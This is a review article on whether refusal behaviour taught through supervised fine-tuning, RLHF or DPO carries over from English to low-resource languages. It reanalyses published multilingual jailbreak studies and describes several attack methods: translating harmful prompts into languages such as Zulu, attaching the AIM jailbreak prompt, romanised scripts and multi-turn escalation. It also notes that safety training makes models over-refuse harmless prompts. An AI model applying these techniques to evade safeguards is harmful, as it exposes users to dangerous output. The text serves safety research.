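# How refusal learned by supervised or preference-based safety training carries over from English to other languages

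## How refusal is trained and how its spread across languages is tested

Companies that release large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. The refusals do not always carry over to other languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT in four languages how to hide self-injury. It declined in English and Chinese, but its replies in Thai and Swahili tended to be unsafe. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translation alone is no longer an effective way to get a harmful prompt past the safeguards. Researchers still disagree about why the refusal did not carry over, and part of the disagreement is about how the model learned to refuse.

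Models are taught to refuse in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Researchers disagree about whether refusals learned in one of these ways carry over better to other languages, especially those with little text to train on. Some think the choice hardly matters, because the model's earlier training on raw text sets the limit. Others find that preference training carries over better, and still others that supervised training does as well if the examples are chosen carefully. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) reports that current language technology includes only a very small number of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Nobody is going to write safety data for all the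 others, so covering them depends on how well refusals carry over.

### Pretraining and imitation

A model starts with pretraining. It processes a very large body of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually comes next (a word or a piece of one) gets a higher probability. Write π for the model and t₁, t₂, … for the tokens of a text. Then

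pretraining loss = −Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where π(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token tᵢ after the tokens before it, and log is the natural logarithm. A loss is a number that training pushes down. This one would reach zero only if the model gave every actual next token a probability of 1. Most of what a model can do in Swahili comes from this stage, and nothing in the loss favours refusing anything.

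SFT keeps the same loss and changes the text. The data now consist of requests x, each with an answer y⁺ that the developers want to see, and the loss covers only the answer:

SFT loss = −log π(y⁺ | x)

Here π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model, given x, writes the whole of y⁺, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Training averages the loss over all examples. In safety training, x is a harmful request and y⁺ is a refusal or some other safe reply. For instance, *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes on harmful prompts with ethical responses.

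### Learning from pairs

Preference data add a worse answer, y⁻, to each request. The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with a second model, the reward model, that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score, r(x, y). Developers usually build the reward model by adding a layer that outputs the score to the SFT model, so it starts with the same knowledge of each language as the model it will grade.

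To fit the scores to the pairs one needs an assumption about how scores and preferences hang together. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability: a difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 about 88%. The loss follows directly:

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

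This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A reward model that scores a refusal at 5 and a harmful answer at 3 gets the same loss as one that scores them at 1 and −1.

Then the language model itself goes back into training. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes up this quantity:

RLHF objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

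The average is over requests x from the training set and the answers y that the current model π writes to them. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly moving away from that copy is penalized. Averaged over the model's answers, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

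An answer is a string of discrete tokens, so ordinary gradient descent cannot work backward from the score through the text. Developers therefore use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes high-scoring answers more likely and limits the size of each update. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used the sequence that became standard: SFT, then a reward model, then PPO. Because a model trained with RLHF has normally gone through SFT as well, comparisons of RLHF with SFT mostly compare SFT plus RLHF with SFT alone.

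Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective and note that its best solution has a known form: π(y | x) is π₀(y | x) times exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a normalising term Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solved for the reward, this gives

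r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the request. Put this expression into the reward-model loss, where only a difference of rewards appears, and Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but the language model and its frozen copy:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

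Basic DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, while RLHF trains it on scores for new answers it generates during training. Some methods mix the two approaches. For example, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes SFT followed by DPO on answers sampled from the model itself.

### One pair of answers under both losses

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.20 to a particular refusal of one harmful request and 0.20 to a particular harmful answer. The remaining 0.60 is spread over all other responses. (Real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.) With β = 1, the table gives both losses before training and for three possible states after training, A, B and C.

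| State | Refusal | Harmful answer | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 2.30 | 0.12 |

In state B, the SFT loss is −log 0.40, or 0.92. For DPO, the probability of the refusal has doubled and that of the harmful answer has fallen to a quarter, so the difference inside σ is log 2 − log ¼ = log 8. σ is then 8/9, and the DPO loss is −log(8/9), or 0.12.

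The SFT loss is the same in A and B because it does not include the probability of the harmful answer. SFT directly raises only the probability of the refusal. Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of some other reply must fall, but the loss does not depend on whether that reply is the harmful answer or a harmless one. The DPO loss differs considerably between A and B. Its update pushes the refusal up and the harmful answer down, with a weight that shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly, from ½ before training to 1/9 in state B.

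In state C, the refusal has become less likely than before training, yet the DPO loss is as low as in B because the probability of the harmful answer has fallen by an even larger factor. DPO lowers the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one, but doesn't guarantee that the good one becomes more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents that the probability of the preferred answer often falls during DPO, and that the lost probability can shift to answers with the opposite meaning. In one case, training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct (an open model from Meta) refuse unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

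When DPO and SFT are compared on "the same data", DPO can still get more information. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, give DPO both answers of each pair and SFT only the preferred one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) does the same. This seems hard to avoid, because SFT has no use for an answer that the model should not give. But DPO then differs from SFT in both its loss and the information it gets, and either could explain a better result. Aakanksha and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick the preferred answers. To see how much this selection contributed, they also fine-tuned a model on answers drawn at random from the pairs.

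### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has plenty of text and other data to train on, a low-resource language has little, and a medium-resource language falls in between. Studies define these categories differently. Deng and colleagues classify languages by their share of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. A language counts as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, use the classes of Joshi and colleagues, which consider both raw text and labelled data (text that people have annotated for a task). Shen and colleagues follow the categories of NLLB, Meta's project for translation among 200 languages.

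The schemes differ on languages that matter in this literature. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues class it as mid-resource. Arabic and Hindi are medium-resource in the first scheme and high-resource in the second. An average over "low-resource languages" may therefore cover Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in one paper, and in another Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, which have much less text available. Such averages are not comparable, so when two studies seem to conflict, the first thing to check is which languages each one tested.

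Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, argue that sorting languages by available data alone may not always be correct, and they find wide disparity even among languages in the same group. For transfer, the relevant quantity is presumably how much text in each language the model was pretrained on. Developers often do not publish that, so resource level serves as a stand-in.

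### Three designs and what each can answer

People cite quite different experiments as evidence on whether refusal "transfers", and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

In the cleanest design, researchers train a model to refuse using only English data and test it in languages absent from the safety data. Any new refusals in Igbo, for example, must then have spread from English. Researchers can answer the question of transfer directly by running SFT and preference training side by side in this way. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) includes an English-only arm, but only for DPO. It also has arms with all 12 of its languages, with six high-resource languages, and with every language except English. The amount of data grows with the number of languages, from 2,889 samples in the English arm to 34,668 in the 12-language arm, so a difference between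 those two arms could come from the extra languages or from twelve times as much training data.

Multilingual safety training uses data in several languages, usually machine-translated from English. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages and trained every method they compared on the resulting 700 pairs. This design shows which method makes better use of the same data when the data exist in each language. It reveals little about spread from English, because the model has also been trained on refusals in other languages, such as Swahili. Translations into low-resource languages are also often poor, and bad text may harm one method more than another. Aakanksha and colleagues instead had native speakers write harmful prompts in each language, and used a language model to multiply them. Researchers can still learn something about transfer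 from multilingual training if they hold some languages back. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, languages absent from the training set gained nearly as much as those in it.

Other studies test finished commercial models such as GPT-4 or Llama-2-chat (Meta's chat version of its Llama 2 model). Their developers combine SFT and RLHF, patch weaknesses that testers find, and may add filters outside the model that check requests and replies. Tests on these models show how exposed users are, but not which method is responsible, because nobody outside the company can study each stage separately. Shen and colleagues note that Meta did not disclose the languages or sources of Llama-2-chat's safety data, so we cannot tell whether its refusals in Hausa came from training in English. Yong and colleagues likewise say that their attack on GPT-4 shows how the safeguards fail, but not why.

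Shen and colleagues ran all three designs starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained it with SFT and RLHF on English alone, trained it again with both methods on translations covering ten languages, and compared the results with Llama-2-chat. Comparing Llama-2-chat as "RLHF" with their own fine-tuned models as "SFT" cannot isolate the effect of the training method on how refusal carries over, because Meta's model also differs from theirs in the amount and kind of training data.

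### Counting the replies

Researchers typically score a model by sending it harmful prompts, translating the replies into English, and having people or another model sort them as harmful, harmless (including refusals), or irrelevant or nonsensical. The numbers of replies in these categories are H, R, and I, respectively, and the total is N = H + R + I.

The attack success rate is the share of prompts on which the attack worked, and there are two versions of it:

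attack success rate (Yong and colleagues) = H / N

attack success rate (Zhao and colleagues) = (H + I) / N

Yong and colleagues count only harmful replies as successes. Deng and colleagues compute the same fraction and call it the unsafe rate. For Zhao and colleagues an attack fails only if the model gives a meaningful refusal, so that an unrelated reply goes down as a success. Shen and colleagues use two other measures, which they report together:

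harmful rate = H / (H + R)

following rate = 1 − I / N

The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies. The following rate is the share of prompts that get a relevant reply, and a refusal counts as relevant. Multiplying the two rates gives H / N, the first version of the attack success rate. If 100 prompts produce 30 harmful replies, 10 refusals and 60 irrelevant replies, the attack success rate is 30% by the first formula and 90% by the second. The harmful rate is 75% and the following rate is 40%. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on which formula is used.

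Studies also define the groups differently. Yong and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the model claims not to understand the language. Deng and colleagues count any reply without harmful content as safe, even if it doesn't refuse, whereas Shen and colleagues require the model to recognise the malicious intent and refuse. Sorting replies into the groups seems fairly reliable. In a preliminary test by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human raters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

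None of these formulas counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything in every language would have an attack success rate and a harmful rate of zero and a following rate of 100%. *How I Aligned Your Model* therefore adds harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, and finds that safety training often makes models refuse more of these harmless prompts too.

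## What translated harmful prompts revealed about refusals learned in English

In 2023 two research groups translated harmful English prompts into other languages and counted how often OpenAI's models gave harmful answers. People still cite the results as evidence that refusals learned in English do not carry over to low-resource languages. The results are now three years old, and the best-known number depends on a counting method that people often leave out when they repeat it.

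### Where the 79% comes from

Yong and colleagues machine-translated the 520 harmful instructions of AdvBench, a widely used English test set, into twelve languages, four from each resource class. (Later work calls multilingual versions of this set AdvBench-X.) They gave the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and sorted the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to fewer than 1% of the English originals. The headline figure for the low-resource languages is 79%.

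That figure counts a prompt as a success if GPT-4 gave a harmful reply in at least one of the four low-resource languages. It describes an attacker who tries all four and keeps whatever works. No single language came near it:

| Resource class | Harmful replies in each language (%) | Average of the four (%) | Any of the four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Zulu 53, Scots Gaelic 43, Hmong 29, Guarani 16 | 35 | 79 |
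| Medium | Bengali 13, Thai 10, Hebrew 7, Ukrainian 2 | 8 | 22 |
| High | Hindi 7, Arabic 4, Mandarin 3, Italian 1 | 3 | 11 |

The 79% often appears next to a figure of "under 15%" for high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, repeats both figures. But the 79% allows four tries, while the 15% is a ceiling for single languages, with one try each. With four tries, the rates are 79% for low-resource languages and 11% for high-resource ones. With one try, they are 35% and 3%. The gap is very large either way, but a single harmful request in Zulu got a harmful answer only about half the time.

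GPT-4's refusals in these languages seem to have been erratic. If the same prompts had succeeded in every language, the combined success rate would equal the highest single rate, 53%. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, it would be about 84%. The actual rate was 79%, and more than half of the prompts that failed in Zulu succeeded in at least one of the other three languages. GPT-4 therefore did not refuse a fixed set of topics in all four languages and answer the rest. However, translation errors that differ from language to language could produce the same pattern, and Yong and colleagues did not investigate how much of the result mistranslation explains.

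A low attack success rate did not always mean that GPT-4 refused. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the replies were unclear, often because GPT-4 just named the language or translated the prompt into English. It refused only 5% of the Hmong prompts, compared with 45% of the Scots Gaelic ones, yet the attack success rate was lower in Hmong.

When GPT-4 did comply, many of its answers were coherent and on topic, though less detailed than its answers to AIM, a well-known English jailbreak prompt that succeeded 56% of the time. Yong and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4 showed "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model's abilities extend to an area that its safety training does not cover. This term describes the failure but does not explain why it happens.

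### MultiJail and a supervised remedy

Deng and colleagues built their own test set, MultiJail, from 315 harmful English prompts. Fifteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's records of red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. Human translation removes one of the doubts about machine-translated AdvBench, but the translation method made little difference for ChatGPT, whose average unsafe rate rose from 10.2% to 11.2% when Deng and colleagues reran it on machine translations.

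The unsafe rates, in percent, were:

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |

This is the source of the claim that prompts in low-resource languages are about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful content. But each class had only three languages, and Bengali alone raised ChatGPT's low-resource average considerably. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 28% in Bengali but only 8% in Swahili and 9% in Javanese. Without Bengali, the low-resource average falls to about 8%, below the medium-resource average. ChatGPT also had the same unsafe rate in Swahili as in Vietnamese, which is classed as high-resource. GPT-4's rates fit the claim better, at 13% in Bengali, 6% in Swahili and 11% in Javanese.

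GPT-4's low-resource rate was 10% in this study but 79% in that of Yong and colleagues, mostly because the two groups chose different low-resource languages and Yong and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if it worked in any of four languages. Their choices included Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which are much lower-resource than Bengali or Javanese. When Deng and colleagues combined their own three low-resource languages in the same way, GPT-4's rate rose from 10% to 23%. The two sets of prompts were about equally hard for GPT-4. Both groups tested the same version of the model, and its rates were similar in four of the five languages that appear in both studies. They were 13.3% and 12.7% for Bengali, 3.7% and 3.5% for Arabic, and within two points of each other for Mandarin and Italian. Only Thai differed much (10% and 5%).

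In a second test, Deng and colleagues attached the English AIM prompt to each MultiJail prompt. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English then rose to 81% and GPT-4's to 41%. The language hardly mattered any more for ChatGPT, whose rate was 82% in high-resource languages and 79% in low-resource ones. They suspect that the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision and so hides the differences between languages.

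The proposed remedy, Self-Defence, is supervised fine-tuning on multilingual data. Fifty English examples, 15 of them unsafe requests with safe answers and 35 ordinary questions, were translated into the nine other languages. This produced 500 examples, only 150 of them refusals. Fine-tuning on them cut ChatGPT's average unsafe rate from 10.2% to 4.0% on plain prompts, and from 81% to 60% on prompts with the AIM jailbreak attached.

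As Deng and colleagues raised the share of unsafe requests in the Self-Defence data from none to all, ChatGPT became safer but did worse on multilingual tests of inference and common sense. They think this may be because the refusals were too curt, since most just declined with a brief explanation. SeaLLM-v2, an open model with safety tuning for Southeast Asian languages, did better in those languages than both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Like the Self-Defence results, this suggests that safety data in a language help in that language.

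### How things stand in 2026

Small open models still often comply with harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 AdvBench prompts into 18 languages, grouped into four tiers from high-resource to low-resource. It tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B. On plain translations, Llama's attack success rate was about 8% in the top tier and over 70% in the two lowest. It reached 100% in Yoruba. In the lowest tier, Qwen averaged about 55% and Aya about 35%.

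These rates are not comparable with those from 2023. Ifebi and colleagues count every reply that a classifier does not label a refusal as a success. They first removed incoherent replies, but their filter looked only for the wrong language, garbled characters and very short answers, so a fluent reply that misses the point of the prompt still counts as a success. Under this rule, GPT-4's 2023 result in Hmong would have been around 95% instead of 29%. Llama's 100% in Yoruba means that it never refused, but doesn't show how often it gave harmful help. The figures for Aya are also hard to reconcile, because the paper gives it an average of 35% in the lowest tier but elsewhere reports that it complied 95% of the time there.

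The tiers predict refusal only roughly. Hindi and Swahili share a tier, yet plain Hindi translations succeeded 15% of the time on Llama, while Swahili prompts succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen and 95% on Aya. Script also matters. Korean prompts in Latin letters succeeded 98% of the time on Aya, although Korean is in the second-highest tier, and French prompts in altered spelling never did. Prompts that mixed English with another language worked to some degree in every tier. Ifebi and colleagues also looked inside the models and argue that the refusal mechanism is intact but harmful requests in low-resource languages often fail to trigger it.

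The claim that translation alone no longer gets harmful prompts past commercial models' refusals rests on *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. The paper tested seven models from five companies, all released in 2024 or early 2025, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the translated prompts in any language, with 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili.

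They compare this with the 83% rate that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili and take the difference as a sign that safeguards have improved. But the 83% is ChatGPT's rate with the AIM prompt attached. On plain Swahili prompts, which the new test used, ChatGPT's rate in 2023 was 8%, so there is no sign that the rate for Swahili has fallen.

The Zulu results are better evidence of progress. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 53% of Zulu prompts in 2023, while its successor GPT-4o did so for less than 10%. The two tests used different prompts, but AdvBench and MultiJail gave similar rates for GPT-4 in most of the languages they share, so easier prompts probably don't explain a drop of that size. However, the new test used only the 47 prompts with the best machine translations, so one reply changes a rate by about two percentage points. English had the lowest harmful rate for every model. The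 overall difference between languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but a test with so few prompts could easily miss a moderate gap.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* also tested conversations that spread a harmful aim over several messages, and these still worked. Harmful rates ran from 53% to 84% in English, from 42% to 71% in Swahili, and lower in Xhosa and Zulu, where the models produced more nonsense. Refusals already failed in English, so these attacks did not depend on low-resource languages. When native speakers took over the conversations, success rose by about 12 points in Xhosa and 13 in Zulu. The paper attributes the rise to better translation, but human testers also raised the English rate by 15 points, with no translation involved. Much of the gain may come from people adapting to a model's replies, which a fixed script cannot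 do.

Developers' own figures for newer models are high, but they cover few languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports results for single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model did not help with the requested harm in 96.3% of replies without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and 98.5% on claude.ai. It refused only 0.09% of harmless requests in the same languages, also without a system prompt, so it did not get its score by refusing everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that these models gave somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests than other recent Claude models did.

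None of the seven languages is low-resource, so the results don't show how well refusal carries over to languages such as Hausa or Zulu. The 96.3% rate for Opus 5 is also an average over all seven, which could hide a weak language. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate could be 99% in six of them and 80% in the seventh. A gap like that is probably not present, because Anthropic traces the shortfall of Opus 5 against earlier models mainly to two topics, illegal substances and disordered eating. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions only minimal differences between the same seven languages.

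Translated prompts also leave out harms that nobody considered when writing the English prompts. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. They find that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions, and that the gap between low- and high-resource languages persists.

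### Why the failures do not single out SFT or RLHF

GPT-4's results can't be attributed specifically to RLHF, the method OpenAI is known for, because several different training histories could produce the same figures of about 1% in Italian and 53% in Zulu. OpenAI might have used refusals in a dozen major languages for SFT and only English data for RLHF, or the reverse. GPT-4 would then have been trained directly to refuse in Italian, and only the Zulu result would be evidence about how refusal spreads to other languages. Or all the safety data might have been in English, with refusal carrying over to Italian but not to Zulu because GPT-4 had seen far more Italian in pretraining. It is therefore partly an assumption that GPT-4 learned its refusals in English.

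Newer models do not help much with this. Anthropic mentions fine-tuning and workers who supply preferences in its accounts of training Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but does not name the languages of the safety data. We can't learn more about the method from GPT-4o's lower Zulu rate. We also can't learn more from Aya's lead over Llama in the lowest tier of Ifebi and colleagues, because the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

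Self-Defence comes closest to an experiment on training, because Deng and colleagues added SFT to the finished ChatGPT model and measured the effect. However, the new data contained every language they tested, which ChatGPT's earlier safety training may not have, and they trained no second copy on preference pairs for comparison, so the success of Self-Defence doesn't show that SFT works where RLHF had failed.

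## First view: pretraining, not the training method, limits transfer

Separating the effects of SFT and RLHF requires training the same model both ways on known data. Shen and colleagues did this in a paper posted in January 2024, and concluded that neither method does much for low-resource languages because the bottleneck is pretraining. On this view, a model pretrained on very little Igbo will hardly learn to refuse in Igbo, whichever way developers train it afterwards.

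The English-only runs support part of this view. Refusals did not carry over to low-resource languages with either training method, and the two methods differed very little there. It is much less clear whether pretraining is the reason.

### GPT-4 in eighteen languages

Shen and colleagues began with a test much like that of Yong and colleagues. They used Meta's NLLB-1.3B model to translate AdvBench prompts into other languages and GPT-4's replies back into English, and had GPT-4 itself sort the replies.

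In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate never exceeded 2% and the following rate never fell below 98%. In nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate averaged 30%, ranging from 25% in Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and the following rate averaged 74%, ranging from 65% in Kamba (a language of Kenya) to 82% in Armenian. (The paper's introduction gives averages of 35% and 80%, which do not match its own table.) So in these languages GPT-4 refused less often and also missed the point of the prompt more often. Such gaps have persisted. *LSR* (2026), a test of refusal in four West African languages, reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35% to 55% in those languages.

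### Llama 2 trained on English refusals

To look for the cause, Shen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training. They used HH-RLHF, a set of English answer pairs from Anthropic in which people had marked the better answer. For RLHF they ran 1,000 steps of PPO. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters fixed and adjusts a small number of added ones.

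They tested each model in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). These are the harmful rates, in percent, before and after training on English data alone:

| Model | English | Other four high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 2 | 86 | 75.3 | 80.4 |
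| SFT in English | 43 | 71.3 | 79.6 (printed as 81.6) |
| RLHF in English | 60 | 70.3 | 79.2 |

SFT halved the harmful rate in English, and RLHF lowered it by 26 points. In the four other high-resource languages, the average rate fell by only 4 points with SFT and 5 with RLHF, and in the low-resource languages it barely changed.

The SFT rates for the five low-resource languages are 85, 76, 80, 85 and 72, which average 79.6%, not the printed 81.6%. The printed figure would mean that English SFT made the model slightly worse in these languages. With the corrected average, SFT and RLHF are within half a point of each other.

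Differences this small are uninformative, because only about a quarter of the replies in the low-resource languages were relevant and so counted towards the harmful rate. With 100 prompts per language, a harmful rate of 80% would be based on about 25 replies and have a standard error of 8 points. Even with all 520 AdvBench prompts, the standard error would be about 3.5 points. Under English RLHF, the rate fell by 11 points in Hausa and rose by 9 in Kamba, which looks like noise of roughly this size.

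RLHF passed on a larger share of its English gain to the other high-resource languages (5 points out of 26) than SFT did (4 out of 43). I would not put weight on this as an argument for RLHF either, because the gains in those languages differ by only one point, and the SFT average combines an 8-point drop in Chinese with a 6-point rise in French.

English SFT lowered the Spanish harmful rate only from 79% to 73%, but when the SFT data included Spanish translations, the rate fell to 54%. Llama 2 therefore had enough Spanish to learn to refuse in Spanish, so a lack of Spanish alone doesn't explain why English SFT had so little effect. Whatever else limited transfer to Spanish may well have limited transfer to Igbo and Hausa too, on top of any shortage of pretraining text.

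### Training on translations, and on Kamba alone

For the multilingual runs, Shen and colleagues translated the training data into all the test languages with NLLB-1.3B and pooled the results. The harmful rates, in percent, were:

| Language | Untuned Llama 2 | Multilingual SFT | Multilingual RLHF | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource average | 77.4 | 57.4 | 66.0 | 35.6 |
| Low-resource average | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.0 | 57.0 |
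| Hausa | 89 | 69 | 78 | 49 |
| Igbo | 82 | 70 | 79 | 69 |
| Mongolian | 83 | 73 | 75 | 64 |
| Urdu | 74 | 68 | 80 | 59 |
| Kamba | 74 | 73 | 78 | 44 |

SFT did better than RLHF in all ten languages. Since RLHF started from the SFT model, the reinforcement-learning stage undid part of SFT's gain. In the low-resource languages, it undid about three quarters of that gain.

SFT and RLHF both helped more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, but the difference is smaller than the paper claims. Its table lists high-resource improvements of 23.0 points for SFT, 14.4 for RLHF and 44.8 for Llama-2-chat. Shen and colleagues appear to have calculated these from the low-resource baseline of 80.4 instead of the high-resource baseline of 77.4. The correct improvements are 20.0, 11.4 and 41.8 points. The table's low-resource improvements (9.8, 2.4 and 23.4) are correct, but the accompanying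 text gives less than 7 points for SFT and zero for RLHF.

Results also varied considerably between the languages within these averages. With SFT, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa, as much as the high-resource average, but by only 1 point in Kamba. Urdu has far more text on the web than Hausa or Igbo, so if pretraining text set the limit, we would expect its harmful rate to fall more than theirs. It fell by only 6 points, compared with 20 in Hausa and 12 in Igbo. With so few relevant replies per language, I wouldn't call this a refutation, but the order is not what the pretraining view predicts.

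Shen and colleagues also trained models on Kamba data alone, so the models saw refusals in Kamba and did not have to transfer them from another language. Even so, the harmful rate in Kamba went from 74% to 75% with SFT and to 78% with RLHF, and the average over all five low-resource languages stayed at about 81% with both methods. This is the most direct evidence for the view that a model can't learn to refuse in a language it barely knows. Shen and colleagues report that SFT on low-resource languages generally brought no benefit, but they give full figures only for Kamba, which was also the language that responded least to SFT in the multilingual runs.

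*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), by contrast, reports that a model trained on Hausa safety data, with SFT followed by DPO, refused every harmful Hausa prompt. With SFT alone on the study's hand-checked data, the model also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, and DPO reduced this to 11%. However, 94–95% of the refusals after DPO were rated low quality. The study attributes this to DPO's loss, which does not reward fluent Hausa. If this is typical, weak command of a language limits how well a model words its refusals more than how well it decides when to refuse.

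### Why RLHF did worse

Shen and colleagues traced the weak RLHF results to the reward model. In high-resource languages, it gave the better of two answers the higher score 63.3% of the time. In low-resource languages, it did so 49.4% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing, so PPO was in effect training the model on random scores. Adding Contrast Instruction, a technique meant to make reward models more consistent, raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

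This explains the multilingual runs well, but not the English-only runs, in which the reward model only had to judge English. RLHF still did worse than SFT in English (60% against 43%), so the run had a problem unrelated to low-resource languages. Even the 63.3% is a weak signal to train on. Shen and colleagues compared SFT with a short PPO run that used a poor reward model, and better preference training might have transferred better.

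Later work shows that reward models can carry over quite well between languages that the underlying model knows. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model trained in one language to improve answers in another. On summarization in six languages, this worked slightly better than training a new reward model on translated preference data, with average win rates over the SFT model of 58.8% and 57.5%, respectively. The researchers suspect that a reward model in the same language picks up superficial quirks of wording that the language model then learns to exploit, and that a reward model from another language is less prone to this. They tested only summarization and dialogue, so the results don't directly show how refusal transfers.

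In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs, and others on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On safety, one of the areas they tested, the English-trained models were right 82.6–89.3% of the time in these four languages, and beat the models trained on translations by 0.2 to 4.5 points in every comparison. They argue that training on English disturbs the base model's internal representations least, and so preserves what the model already knows about other languages. Translation errors in the other training sets may also explain some of the difference.

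Reward models are less reliable in languages with less text. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 languages, none as scarce as Kamba, and found that the ten best reward models lost about 6 points of accuracy on safety compared with English. The losses ranged from about 3 points for GPT-4 Turbo to more than 11 for two smaller models, one of them trained with DPO. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) reports a drop of 18.4% in low-resource languages for a mix of reward models and language models that act as judges. Many of these did worse than guessing on safety overall, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. In a separate test on 122 languages, *MM-Eval* found that the scores for good and bad answers moved closer together as languages became scarcer. One judge gave the same good answer 5 out of 5 in English and 1 in Malayalam.

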